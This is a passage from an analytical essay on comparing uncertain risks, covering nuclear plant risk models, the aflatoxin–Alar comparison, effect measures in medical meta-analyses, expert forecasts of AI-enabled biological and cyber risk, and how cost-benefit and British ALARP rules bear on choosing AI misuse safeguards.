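A core can also melt for reasons unrelated to feedwater, and this shared risk moves the ratio towards 1, as does harm that neither of two safeguards prevents. If a fraction *s* of B's core melts begin with a loss of feedwater, A's total risk is 1 − s × (1 − x) times B's. With *x* at 5%, that is 0.525 if feedwater accounts for half of B's risk and 0.905 if it accounts for a tenth. Estimating the size of A's advantage therefore requires some knowledge of the rest of the plant, but A is safer in both cases.

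Weinberg also compared reactors with dams. About 1,500 reactor-years had passed since the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, which suggested to him that a core melt would probably happen less than once in 1,000 reactor-years. Risk assessments predicted less than once in 10,000. Dams had failed about once in 10,000 dam-years, over a record of many hundreds of thousands of dam-years. He considered these figures good enough for a rough judgment of how safe reactors were compared to dams. But almost none of the uncertainty cancels in this comparison. The ratio is about as uncertain as the estimate for reactors, because the figure for dams is well known and adds little uncertainty of its own.

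### One failure rate for identical parts

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, tells analysts in detail how to handle shared uncertainties. In *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017) explain that analysts typically use data from all similar pumps to estimate how often one pump fails. If the estimate is too low for one pump, it is too low for the others. Drouin and colleagues therefore call for joint sampling, in which each simulation run uses the same failure rate for every pump in the group.

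Within a single plant, joint sampling makes the result more uncertain instead of less. Drouin and colleagues give the example of two valves in parallel, where the system fails only if both valves fail to open. To add some invented numbers, suppose each valve's chance of failure is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%, which averages 1%. If an analyst draws the two chances separately, the average chance that both valves fail is 1% × 1%, or 0.01%. But if the valves really have the same chance, the probability that both fail is either 0.0001% or 0.0361%, which averages 0.0181%. Separate sampling understates the risk by almost half. In general,

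mean of X² = (mean of X)² + variance of X

so the error grows with the uncertainty about X. It is also larger when more than two identical parts have to fail.

Identical parts also limit what cancels in Weinberg's comparison. If A's extra train is the same as its first, and the trains fail independently for any given failure rate, then *x* equals *q*. Loss of feedwater then melts cores *f* × *q* times a year in B and *f* × *q*² times a year in A, so A's risk is *q* times B's. If *q* could be anything from 0.1% to 1.9%, this ratio is uncertain by a factor of 19. It is still more certain than either reactor's absolute risk, because *f* cancels.

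Knowing each part's failure rate exactly would not be enough to estimate how often a whole system fails, because one fault can disable several parts at once. Drouin and colleagues stress that these common-cause failures are a separate problem from uncertainty about failure rates, and that a model should allow for both. A developer that adds a second classifier to its first would face the same problem. If each classifier misses 5% of harmful requests, only 0.25% get past both when their mistakes are unrelated, but 5% still do if the classifiers learned from the same examples and miss the same requests.

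### Changes that touch a poorly modelled part

A plant operator must estimate how a proposed change would affect risk. The NRC's guidance lets the operator leave out parts of the risk that the change does not affect. For instance, if a plant's risk model does not cover fires, the operator can restrict the change so that it involves no equipment that limits the effects of a fire. The fire risk then cancels out when the operator calculates the increase in risk. The operator still needs an absolute figure, because the NRC's guidelines for changes to a plant's licensing basis are based on the total risk as well as the increase.

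An analyst has to check for each change that the omitted part stays the same. Drouin and colleagues mention tornadoes, which an analyst may leave out because barriers protect the plant from flying debris. If workers temporarily move a barrier, that reason no longer holds.

Zhu (2004), in *Criteria for Assessing the Quality of Nuclear Probabilistic Risk Assessments*, studied a reactor operator's proposal to let a cooling-water pump be out of service for 100 hours instead of 25. Zhu calculated how this would change the frequency of core damage, with and without common-cause failures of the pumps. Two of these failures scored relatively low on the standard measures of importance, which made their omission harder to spot, but a model without them greatly underestimated the increase in risk from the longer outages.

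For example, suppose a plant's total risk is 100 units, of which the model covers 98 and misses 2. A change raises the part in the model to 99 and the missing part to 6. The total risk rises by 5 units, but the model's estimate rises by only 1. The model's estimate of the original total was 2% too low, while its estimate of the change is 80% too low, so the absolute estimate is much more accurate than the comparison.

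Deliberate caution can also distort comparisons. An analyst who only needs to show that a risk is below some limit can exaggerate it to be safe. But Drouin and colleagues warn that exaggerating some contributors to the risk can hide the ones that matter most, which makes the analysis less useful for judging relative importance. The conservative assumptions that Clymer and colleagues recommend for a safety case have the same drawback. If they overstate the remaining risk more for one safeguard than for another, the worse safeguard may rank first.

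### Aflatoxin and Alar

Unlike two reactors of similar design, which share most of their parts, two chemicals in different foods may share almost nothing. Aflatoxin is a poison from a mould that can grow on peanuts, and Alar is a chemical that growers used on apples. *Toward less misleading comparisons of uncertain risks* (Finkel, 1995) re-examined a claim that the aflatoxin in peanut butter was "18 times worse" than the Alar in apple juice.

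The number 18 came from dividing one single-number estimate by another. Finkel instead used a Monte Carlo simulation to find the range of plausible ratios. At one end, aflatoxin was nearly 400 times worse than Alar, and at the other, Alar was nearly 40 times worse than aflatoxin, so the comparison did not establish which risk was larger. The best estimates of the ratio were much closer to 1 to 1 than to 18 to 1.

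Little of the uncertainty cancelled because each risk depends on how much of that particular substance people consume and how strongly it causes cancer in humans. A mistake about the amount of mould in peanut butter doesn't affect the estimate for apple juice. Toxicologists may make similar errors for both substances when they use animal tests to estimate the danger to people, but the two chemicals can also behave differently in the body.

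Finkel's range spans a factor of about 16,000, or about 126 on either side of its middle. Two unrelated risks, each uncertain by a factor of 30 in either direction, would produce a range about this wide. The next table shows how much narrower the range would be if two such risks shared some of their uncertainty, measured as variance on a logarithmic scale.

| Share of each risk's uncertainty that is common to both | Factor by which their ratio is uncertain, either way |
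|---|---|
| None | About 120 |
| Half | 30 |
| 90% | 4.6 |
| 99% | 1.6 |

The variance of the ratio falls linearly as the two risks share more of their uncertainty, so the comparison is much more certain than either estimate only when they share nearly all of it.

A regulator asking whether AI creates more danger through cyberattacks or biological weapons faces much the same problem as someone comparing aflatoxin with Alar. The two dangers involve different attackers, obstacles and kinds of damage. A developer choosing between two versions of a classifier is closer to Weinberg's engineer comparing two reactors.

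Finkel wanted people to state how uncertain their comparisons of unlike risks are, not to stop making them. Weinberg made a more modest claim for animal tests. He argued that a substance that causes cancer very powerfully at high doses is more likely than a weaker one to cause it at low doses. This can help toxicologists decide which substances to worry about, even if it doesn't let them estimate how many people each one will harm.

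### Do treatments remove a constant share of risk?

The simplest comparisons of safeguards assume that the share of risk each one removes, e, does not depend on K. Doctors need a similar assumption when they apply trial results to patients at higher or lower risk than the participants. Medical researchers have tested that assumption on a large scale.

A patient's *baseline risk* is the chance of a bad outcome without the treatment. The *risk ratio* is the risk with treatment divided by the baseline risk, so it equals 1 − e. The *risk difference* is the absolute change in risk, in percentage points. Many researchers prefer the *odds ratio*, which is the odds with treatment divided by the odds without it. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a risk of 20% means odds of 0.25.

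Suppose a drug lowers the risk of death from 20% to 10% in a trial. How much it would lower the risk for other patients depends on which measure of its effect stays constant.

| Baseline risk | Same risk difference (−10 points) | Same risk ratio for death (0.5) | Same risk ratio for survival (1.125) | Same odds ratio (0.44) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Impossible | 1% | Impossible | 0.9% |
| 20% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
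| 60% | 50% | 30% | 55% | 40% |

The two risk ratios describe the same trial, since halving deaths from 20% to 10% also raises survival from 80% to 90%. But for patients with a baseline risk of 60%, a constant risk ratio for death implies that the drug prevents 30 deaths per 100 patients, while a constant risk ratio for survival implies that it prevents only 5. A claim that a treatment has a constant relative effect is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether the effect is on death or survival.

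Researchers can test these assumptions with meta-analyses, which combine the results of several trials of a treatment. In *Heterogeneity and statistical significance in meta-analysis*, Engels, Schmid and colleagues (2000) examined 125 meta-analyses and found that risk differences usually varied more between trials than odds ratios did, though both often varied by more than chance would explain. The choice of measure rarely affected whether a treatment appeared to work, and the two measures never showed significant effects in opposite directions.

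*Issues in the selection of a summary statistic in meta-analysis* (Deeks, 2002) compared the measures in 551 systematic reviews. Risk ratios and odds ratios were about equally consistent, and both were more consistent on average than risk differences. In a second sample of 114 meta-analyses, treatments meant to prevent a bad outcome had the largest absolute benefits in the trials with the highest baseline risks. We would expect this if such treatments remove a roughly constant share of the risk, as in the third column of the table.

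A more direct test is to check how well the result of one trial can be predicted from the others. Furukawa, Guyatt and Griffith (2002), in *Can we individualize the 'number needed to treat'?*, made 1,843 such comparisons for each measure, using 55 meta-analyses. For the odds ratio and for the risk ratio calculated by a method that allows for variation between trials, at least 82% of trials did not differ significantly from the combined result of the others, even when baseline risks differed substantially. For the risk difference, the figure was 54% to 65%. These percentages probably overstate how well all the measures predict, since a small trial's result can be far from the others without the difference being statistically significant.

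Twenty years later, *Empirical comparisons of heterogeneity magnitudes* (Zhao, Slate and colleagues, 2022), the largest study, reanalysed 64,929 meta-analyses from the Cochrane Library, a collection of reviews of medical evidence. It used a statistic called I², the percentage of the variation between trials that reflects real differences rather than chance. I² was higher for the risk difference than for the ratios in about 40% of the meta-analyses, lower in 10% to 15%, and practically the same in the rest.

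### Reasons to doubt the comparison

Some statisticians question whether these results show that relative effects are steadier. Shrier, Poole and Vanderweele, in *Is the risk difference really a more heterogeneous measure?*, point out that the claim comes from surveys that counted how often a statistical test rejected a constant effect. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that such tests can be expected to reject a constant risk difference more often than a constant odds ratio, so they compared the amount of variation, measured by I². But I² has weaknesses too, such as rising with the size of the trials even if the real differences between them stay the same. Zhao and colleagues offer their findings as supporting evidence, not proof.

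There is also a theoretical argument for ratios, which the table illustrates. A drug cannot lower a 2% risk by 10 percentage points, but it can always halve the odds. Wang (2022), in *On the homogeneity of measures for binary associations*, replies that such arguments show only that a measure could take the same value at every baseline risk, not that it does.

The same distinction is at the centre of a dispute about which ratio to use. Doi, Furuya-Kanamori and colleagues (2020), in *Questionable utility of the relative risk in clinical research*, called on researchers to replace the risk ratio with the odds ratio. For a baseline risk r₀, the two have the following relationship:

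risk ratio = odds ratio / (1 + r₀ × (odds ratio − 1))

If the odds ratio stays constant, the risk ratio must move towards 1 as the baseline risk rises. For the drug in the table, the risk ratio rises from 0.45 at a baseline risk of 2% to 0.67 at 60%. Doi and colleagues also analysed 140,620 trials and found no association between the odds ratio and how common the outcome was.

The choice can affect treatment. In one of their examples, a meta-analysis of a therapy for prostate cancer, the odds ratio was 0.64 and the risk ratio 0.75. For patients with a 5% risk of death, the first implies that doctors must treat 58 people to prevent one death, and the second implies 80. (The article gives the baseline risk as 10%, but its figures match 5%.)

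Xiao, Chu and colleagues (2021), in *Odds Ratios are far from "portable"*, called this reasoning circular because it assumes a constant odds ratio and then shows that the odds ratio is constant. They examined 20,198 Cochrane meta-analyses and found that the dependence of each ratio on baseline risk varied by setting. In some settings, the risk ratio carried over well to different baseline risks and the odds ratio did not. They concluded that neither is constant everywhere. Doi's side reaffirmed its position in *The Odds Ratio is "portable" across baseline risk* (2022), and the argument continues. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) still cites Doi's view that one odds ratio can apply to populations with very different baseline risks, while one risk ratio cannot, because no risk can exceed 100%.

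That limit matters less for safeguards than for things that increase risk, because any risk can be halved but a risk of 60% can't be doubled. The two ratios are also nearly equal for rare events. *Pitfalls of using the risk ratio in meta‐analysis* gives risks below about 10% as an example, and in the earlier AI examples an attempt at serious misuse usually had at most a few per cent chance of success. A developer can therefore mostly ignore the choice between the two ratios.

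A treatment's relative risk or odds ratio may not stay constant across patients with different baseline risks. In *Revisiting the relationship between baseline risk and risk under treatment*, Wang, Boissel and Nony (2009) note that both assumptions of constancy rest on purely empirical grounds. They propose a different model, in which patients at moderate risk benefit more than those at low or high risk. If AI safeguards followed a similar pattern, a developer who measured the share of risk a safeguard removes for typical attackers would overestimate the share it removes for the most dangerous ones.

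Ranking two options requires less information than predicting the effect of either. Suppose one drug lowers the risk of death from 20% to 10%, and a second lowers it from 20% to 15%. For patients with a baseline risk of 60%, constant risk ratios imply risks of 30% with the first drug and 45% with the second. Constant odds ratios imply 40% and 51%. The two assumptions give predictions that differ by 10 percentage points for the first drug and about 6 for the second, but the first drug is better under both. The second could be better for these patients only if the first lost much more of its effect at high baseline risks than the second did.

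Xiao and colleagues recommend that researchers report how a treatment's effect varies with baseline risk and other factors. A developer could do something similar by testing two safeguards against amateur and expert red teams. If the same safeguard does better against both teams, the developer has some evidence that the ranking does not depend on who the attackers are, even if each safeguard removes a much smaller share of the risk from experts.

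## What expert estimates of AI risk show

An expert who thinks ten people a year will try to misuse an AI system and one who thinks a thousand will can still agree on which of two safeguards is better. For real experts to agree in this way, they would have to disagree widely about shared factors, such as the number of attempts, and much less about what a safeguard changes. Whether they do can only be checked against their actual estimates. Several groups of experts have now estimated the risk of AI misuse, and their estimates only partly support this idea.

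### A survey of biosecurity experts

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti et al., 2025) reports a survey for the Forecasting Research Institute of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments). Participants estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%.

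The experts then had to suppose that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, and their median estimate rose to 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% when they kept that assumption but added two requirements. Developers would have to keep the weights of the most capable models private and protect the models against jailbreaking, which means getting around a model's safeguards. Companies that make DNA to order would have to screen their customers and orders.

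By these medians, the two measures remove 0.85 percentage points of risk, or 68% of the 1.25% total. But AI had added only 0.95 points to the baseline, so the reduction equals 89% of the increase. Both percentages are correct, so anyone who quotes one needs to say what it is a percentage of.

Calculating the 89% also requires assuming that all the risk the measures removed had been added by AI. Screening DNA orders would stop some attackers who never use AI, so part of the reduction may come out of the original 0.3%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes the 0.3% as unconditional, so it already includes whatever help from AI each expert expected attackers to have by 2028 and is not a forecast for a world without AI.

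### The same medians with and without agreement

A more basic problem is that the 68% comes from dividing one median by another. Suppose only three experts put the risk before the measures at 0.1%, 1.25% and 5%. The table gives two invented sets of their answers for the risk afterwards.

| Expert | Risk before | Risk after (first set) | Share removed | Risk after (second set) | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
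| First | 0.1% | 0.032% | 68% | 0.08% | 20% |
| Second | 1.25% | 0.4% | 68% | 1% | 20% |
| Third | 5% | 1.6% | 68% | 0.4% | 92% |
| Median | 1.25% | 0.4% | 68% | 0.4% | 20% |

Both sets have the medians that Williams and colleagues reported, 1.25% before the measures and 0.4% after. In the first set, the experts' estimates of the risk differ by a factor of fifty, but they agree exactly on the share the measures remove. In the second, two of the three experts think the measures achieve little, and the medians before and after come from different people. The two sets therefore have the same ratio of medians but different medians of the individual ratios. Finding out whether experts agree on a safeguard's effect requires dividing each person's second answer by their first and checking how much the results vary.

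The black lines on the institute's chart of AI abilities show the 95% confidence interval for the median, which shrinks as more people take part, even if their answers stay just as far apart. The lines therefore don't show how much the participants disagree.

Taking the median answer to each question separately may explain an inconsistency in a smaller survey. Righetti had six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters review his model of lone attackers and give their own estimates. For the scenario in which AI coaches novices in both laboratory work and planning, the experts' median for the yearly chance of an epidemic tripled, from 0.2% to 0.6%, but their median for expected deaths rose only 1.4-fold, from 5,000 to 7,000 a year. In Righetti's own estimates, both rise by the same factor. The experts' results may differ because some of them departed from his model, or because the two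 medians came from different people.

### How far apart the forecasters are

In a later study from the institute, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists almost the same question about 2028. This version also counted outbreaks that did at least $1 trillion of damage. The median was again 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200.

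Skilled forecasters also disagreed. Parry and colleagues picked out the 15 people who had best predicted the results of a laboratory trial. The middle half of their estimates still ranged from 0.01% to 0.725%, a factor of more than 70.

Righetti's reviewers also became less certain as a question involved more assumptions about the world. Their 90% ranges typically spanned a factor of about 10 for the number of people able to make a virus, about 100 for the yearly chance of an epidemic and about 1,000 for expected deaths. For some inputs, two reviewers' ranges did not overlap. Righetti considers the evidence weakest on how many people would want to attack and on whether the virus they released would spread. For two safeguards on the same assistant, whether the virus would spread is almost certainly a shared factor, and the number of people who would want to attack often is too.

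Some of this disagreement may come from how participants understood the questions. Answers about whether any known virus could start an epidemic clustered at two extremes, and Righetti noticed that ambiguous wording had confused a few participants. If a question is about a factor that affects both safeguards, two people who interpret it differently will give different absolute estimates but may still agree on how the safeguards compare.

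The reviewers disagreed about whether the number of attempts is the same in the cases being compared. One expected more people of every type to try if AI made success more likely. Another considered raising those numbers but decided that doing so was too speculative, and two more made the same point. This disagreement does not cancel out in the comparison, because it concerns what the AI changes.

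### Forecasts of a laboratory trial

The trial that Parry and colleagues used is a rare case in which experts forecast the results of two options and researchers then measured both. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI for biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks of the kind needed to reconstruct a virus. All of them could use the internet, and one randomly chosen group could also use AI models from the summer of 2025, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. The main outcome was the share of each group that completed all three core tasks.

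| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The virologists had the worst forecasts for both groups, overestimating success by a factor of 4.5 without AI and 7.7 with it. Yet the ratio of their two forecasts was the closest to the actual ratio. It was too high by a factor of 1.7, compared with 2.5 for the superforecasters. Much of the virologists' error seems to have come from generally overestimating how well novices cope in a laboratory. This raised both forecasts, so it mostly cancels when one is divided by the other.

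The superforecasters' results show the limits of this. Their forecast for the internet-only group was almost right, and most of their error was in how much they expected AI to help. Because that error affected only one option, their ratio was further off than their internet-only forecast. When both forecasts are too high, the ratio is always less wrong than the worse forecast, but it can be more wrong than the better one.

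All these ratios come from the medians of small groups of forecasters. The measured ratio is also imprecise. If the trial groups had 76 and 77 members, the percentages correspond to five successes without AI and four with it, and a 95% interval for the true ratio runs from about 0.2 to 2.8. The trial therefore cannot rule out any of the ratios in the table or show whether AI helped or hindered, which is the question that matters for a ranking. It does show that 27% and 40% were far too high for the group with AI.

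Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters answered again, this time knowing the trial's results. The results had surprised most of them, but 30 left their estimate of the outbreak risk unchanged, 26 lowered it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters therefore changed their absolute estimate little after a surprising result about how much AI helps novices, as we would expect if most of the uncertainty comes from other factors.

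The forecasters agreed much more closely on what a later trial would find. For a repeat in 2030, the middle half expected between 8% and 15% of the AI group to succeed, a spread of less than a factor of two, compared with a factor of 200 for the outbreak risk. This difference supports the claim that experts agree more about what a test can measure, but less strongly than it appears to. By the time they made the 2030 forecast, the forecasters had seen the result of the first trial and each other's predictions, and their estimates of the outbreak risk had also moved closer together.

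### From test results to risk

Parry and colleagues also asked what the forecasters would conclude if a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. Their median estimate of outbreak risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. A fivefold higher success rate in the laboratory therefore little more than doubled the estimated risk, presumably because attackers face other obstacles that laboratory help does not remove.

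The same holds in reverse for a safeguard that cuts novices' success from 25% back to 5%. It would remove 80% of their success in the test, but only 57% of the risk (from 0.7% to 0.3%). A developer that used the 80% as its estimate of *e*, the share of risk removed, would therefore overestimate *e*. A safeguard that cuts success further should still rank higher, provided that risk always rises with success and the two safeguards are otherwise alike.

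Experts' answers to hypothetical questions may be a poor guide to what they will think when the hypothesis comes true. In the survey by Williams and colleagues, the median estimate of the risk was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. Most participants did not expect this before 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had reached that level by April 2025. By the experts' own reasoning, the estimate should then have risen to 1.5%. However, the forecasters whom Parry and colleagues surveyed later that year still gave a median of 0.3%.

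The two surveys had different participants and slightly different questions, and some people in the second may not have heard about o3. Still, a relative estimate of "five times the risk" seems to have had little influence on experts' beliefs once its condition was met. An expert's answer to "how much would this classifier reduce the risk?" may be just as weakly related to what that expert later believes.

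### What cyber experts disagreed about

A second test, in cybersecurity, used a different method. The nine experts in the study by Murray and colleagues all worked on ransomware attacks against small companies, in which criminals lock or steal data and demand payment. Each expert made about 50 estimates, discussed them with the others and then revised them.

The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable, while their disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same. The width of an expert's stated range was not always a good sign of how far that expert was from the rest. The correlation between the two averaged 0.38 but varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across individual experts.

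Simulated experts showed a similar pattern. Murray and colleagues had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five cybersecurity specialists with different backgrounds. Its probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower.

This fits the idea that people agree more about what a safeguard would change, since many safeguards work by lowering attackers' chance of success. But Murray and colleagues point out that the pattern may be partly a result of arithmetic. If a step already succeeds 60% of the time, AI can multiply its success rate by at most 1.67, because the rate can't exceed 100%. The number of attackers has no such limit, so an expert could estimate that AI will multiply it by ten.

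Small disagreements about steps can also compound. If one expert's figure is 10% higher than another's for each of seven steps, their estimates for the whole attack differ by a factor of 1.1⁷, or almost two.

These results also show disagreement about comparisons. Murray and colleagues gave all the experts the same baseline, and the experts estimated only how AI would change it. When they disagreed about the number of attackers, they were therefore disagreeing about the ratio of the number with AI to the number without it. In some cases, the human experts' estimate of how many times AI would multiply the total risk was more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. Comparing the world with AI to the world without it does little to remove this disagreement, because AI itself changes the number of attackers.

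Two safeguards on the same AI can be compared with more certainty, because both face the same number of attackers unless one deters more people than the other.

### How much of the uncertainty would cancel?

Murray and colleagues measured how far the distribution of total cyber risk shifts when the value of one factor becomes known. If shared factors caused nearly all the uncertainty, learning one or two of them should make the total much clearer. All four factors in the model contributed to the uncertainty to a similar degree, and none accounted for most of it.

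As a rough calculation, suppose the four factors are independent and each adds a variance of *v* to the logarithm of the risk, for a total of 4*v*. Suppose also that two safeguards differ only in the chance of success they leave, and that the errors in those two chances are unrelated. The other three factors cancel in the ratio of the two risks, so the logarithm of that ratio has a variance of *v* + *v*, or 2*v*.

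On a logarithmic scale, the ratio's standard deviation is then √(2*v* / 4*v*), or 71%, of that for either risk alone. If each risk is uncertain by a factor of 26 either way, like K in the earlier worked example, the ratio is uncertain by a factor of 10. That is less than the factor of 100 for two unrelated risks, but much more than in the worked example, where almost all the uncertainty canceled.

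In practice, more of the uncertainty should cancel than this, because the two chances of success overlap: attackers face the same victims and the same defences whichever safeguard the developer picks. The four factors also may not contribute equally. The simulated experts, who covered eight of the nine scenarios, disagreed less than the human experts did. If they understate disagreement about quantities in particular, the analysis understates the importance of the shared factors.

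### When the two estimates carry different uncertainty

In two of the nine scenarios, espionage by the most capable states and ransomware attacks on large companies, the model implied that the best AI available in 2025 would *lower* the risk. Murray and colleagues give two reasons. The simulated experts thought AI might hinder skilled attackers. They also tended to give narrow, symmetrical ranges where the baseline range was wide and lopsided.

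The second reason can reverse a comparison even if an expert believes that AI helps. Suppose the baseline for some quantity is lognormal, with a median of 100, a 90% range of 10 to 1,000 and a mean of about 266. An expert who thinks AI would raise the quantity by 20% gives a new median of 120, but a narrower 90% range of 60 to 240. The narrower range lowers the mean to about 131, about half its baseline value, even though the median has risen.

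Both estimates should include the uncertainty about the baseline, but here only one does. If the expert had instead given a multiplier of 1.2 and the simulation had applied it to each value drawn for the baseline, the mean would also have risen by 20%. People who estimate the effects of safeguards can make the same mistake by giving a wide range for the harm without a safeguard and a narrow one for the harm with it. The safeguard would then seem to remove risk only because the narrow range understated the chance of extreme harm.

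The published error bars do not correct for this, because they compare the range of risk with AI to a single average baseline. Each simulation run draws all its factors from one expert, which preserves that person's general optimism or pessimism. But the simulation cannot pair each expert's estimate with that expert's baseline, since the experts did not make baselines of their own. One of the human experts apparently overlooked the baseline and gave a figure for attacks with AI that was only a third of it.

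Murray and colleagues nevertheless think their results could be "useful for relative and directional analysis such as risk prioritization". That is reasonable for a model whose absolute figures they do not trust, but they did not test whether its relative figures are more accurate.

### Asking about two safeguards directly

Murray and colleagues left safeguards out of their model because determined attackers could already get around them. They suggest that a later version could include the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access to the AI's dangerous abilities. This factor should multiply only the risk that AI adds, because an attacker without access can still attack by other means. Suppose 20% of attackers get access with safeguard A and 60% with safeguard B. Then A removes 80% of the added risk and B removes 40%, assuming the attackers who get through are as dangerous as those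 who are blocked.

Neither Murray and colleagues nor the Forecasting Research Institute asked the same people to judge two rival safeguards for one AI system. A government could adopt both of the institute's measures, because one applies to AI developers and the other to companies that sell DNA.

Researchers could test directly whether experts' disagreements about AI risk affect the ranking of two safeguards. They would ask each expert to estimate the yearly harm with no safeguard, the share of it that a stricter classifier would remove, and the share that an identity check would remove. They would then calculate each expert's ratio of the two shares. If the harm estimates differed 200-fold but nearly all the ratios lay between 1.5 and 3, the disagreement about the harm would not affect the ranking. But if experts who feared biological attacks preferred one safeguard and those who feared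 cyberattacks preferred the other, their disagreement about the mix of risks would affect it.

The researchers would also need to ask whether either safeguard would change how many people try, since Righetti's reviewers disagreed about a similar question. They could leave out most other questions and ask only about the factors on which the two safeguards differ, which would take experts much less time. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts to find nine who would take part, and the work can take each of them weeks or months.

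## Decisions that still need an absolute estimate

Experts who disagree 200-fold about the yearly harm may all think that one safeguard prevents twice as much of it as another. A developer then knows which safeguard prevents more harm, but may still not know whether either is worth paying for, how much to spend on safeguards in total, or whether its assistant is safe enough to release. These decisions depend on K, the expected yearly harm with no safeguard.

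### Risk removed per dollar and net benefit

In the earlier worked example, safeguard A removed 60% of K and safeguard B removed 30%. Suppose A costs $20 million a year and B costs $5 million. A removes 3% of K per million dollars, and B removes 6%. K cancels in the ratio of these figures, so B removes twice as much risk per dollar whatever the value of K.

B may still be the wrong choice. Risk removed per dollar is a good guide for someone with a fixed budget and many ways to spend it. If the developer had $20 million and could find four measures like B, each removing 30% of what the others left, together they would remove 76% of K, which is more than A does. But if B is the only such measure and there is nothing else to buy, the developer has to choose between removing 60% of K for $20 million and removing 30% while keeping $15 million.

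Whether the extra 30% is worth $15 million depends on K. The net benefit of a safeguard is the risk it removes minus its cost. In millions of dollars a year, that is 0.6 × K − 20 for A and 0.3 × K − 5 for B. B pays for itself if K is above $16.7 million. A costs $15 million more than B and removes another 30% of K, so A is better if K is above $50 million. The next table shows the probability of each case under the distribution used earlier, in which K has a median of $100 million and a 90% range from $3.9 million to $2.6 billion.

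| K, per year | Best choice | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Below $16.7 million | Neither | 18% |
| $16.7 million to $50 million | B | 18% |
| Above $50 million | A | 64% |

For every value of K, safeguard A removes more risk and safeguard B removes more risk per dollar, but the developer still cannot be sure which to buy, or whether to buy either.

The same uncertainty affects the total budget. Suppose the developer can have both safeguards, and each removes its usual share of whatever the other leaves. Together they remove 72% of K for $25 million a year. The developer should then spend nothing if K is below $16.7 million, $5 million a year on B alone if K is between $16.7 million and $47.6 million, and $25 million a year on both if K is higher. A alone is never the best choice, because adding B to it costs so little.

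### How much the average depends on rare disasters

A developer that does not know K can still use the mean of K to pick the option with the highest expected net benefit. The mean is about $710 million, so the expected net benefit is $406 million a year for A and $208 million for B.

However, there is an 84% chance that K is below this mean. The highest 5% of possible values, those above $2.6 billion, contribute 63% of the mean. This doesn't affect the choice here, because A is also better at the median. But suppose A cost $105 million a year, $100 million more than B. A would then be better only if K were above $333 million, which has a 27% probability. A would still have the higher expected value, because the extra risk it removes is worth $213 million on average.

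Suppose a second analyst considers the top 5% of values impossible and drops them. The mean falls to $276 million, removing the extra risk with A is worth only $83 million, and B becomes the better choice. The two analysts agree about the relative likelihood of every value below $2.6 billion. They recommend different safeguards because they disagree about the values above that, for which there is the least evidence. Using the median would end the dispute, but it would ignore the rare catastrophes that many of these safeguards are meant to prevent.

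### Gross disproportion in British safety law

British law similarly requires employers to weigh costs against risks, but it favours safety. Employers must keep many risks "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, explains this test to its inspectors in *ALARP "at a glance"*. The test comes from a 1949 court judgment, *Edwards v National Coal Board*, and requires an employer to adopt a safety measure unless the money, time and trouble it takes are grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. An employer may therefore have to pay for a measure that costs more than its benefits are worth.

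HSE says that spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees is obviously grossly disproportionate, while spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people obviously is not. It has no formula for cases between these extremes. Its principles for cost-benefit analysis, last updated in 2023, include some rules of thumb from a 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. Costs could be up to three times the benefits for risks to workers, twice for low risks to the public, and ten times for high risks to the public.

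To illustrate the test with A and B, let g be the factor by which costs may exceed benefits. A passes against doing nothing if its $20 million cost is at most g × 0.6 × K. If the developer already has B, A passes if its extra $15 million cost is at most g × 0.3 × K.

| Factor, g | A rather than nothing if K is above | A rather than B if K is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary net benefit) | $33.3 million | $50 million |
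| 2 | $16.7 million | $25 million |
| 3 | $11.1 million | $16.7 million |
| 10 | $3.3 million | $5 million |

With a factor of 3, the developer would have to adopt A instead of doing nothing if K were above $11.1 million, which has a probability of 87% under the same distribution. The test lowers this threshold, but the developer still has to judge whether K is above it. The developer also needs K to choose the right row, because a larger initial risk justifies a larger factor. In *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, a circular it has since withdrawn, HSE told inspectors to compare costs and benefits "relative to the baseline risk", which corresponds to K.

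Most employers never need this calculation. HSE normally asks whether they follow recognised good practice, and an employer that prefers another method must show that it controls the risk at least as well. That is a comparison, so K can cancel. HSE expects a full weighing of cost against risk in complex situations and those without relevant good practice, such as new technology. Safeguards for AI assistants would probably need this full weighing, at least until regulators and developers agree on a standard set.

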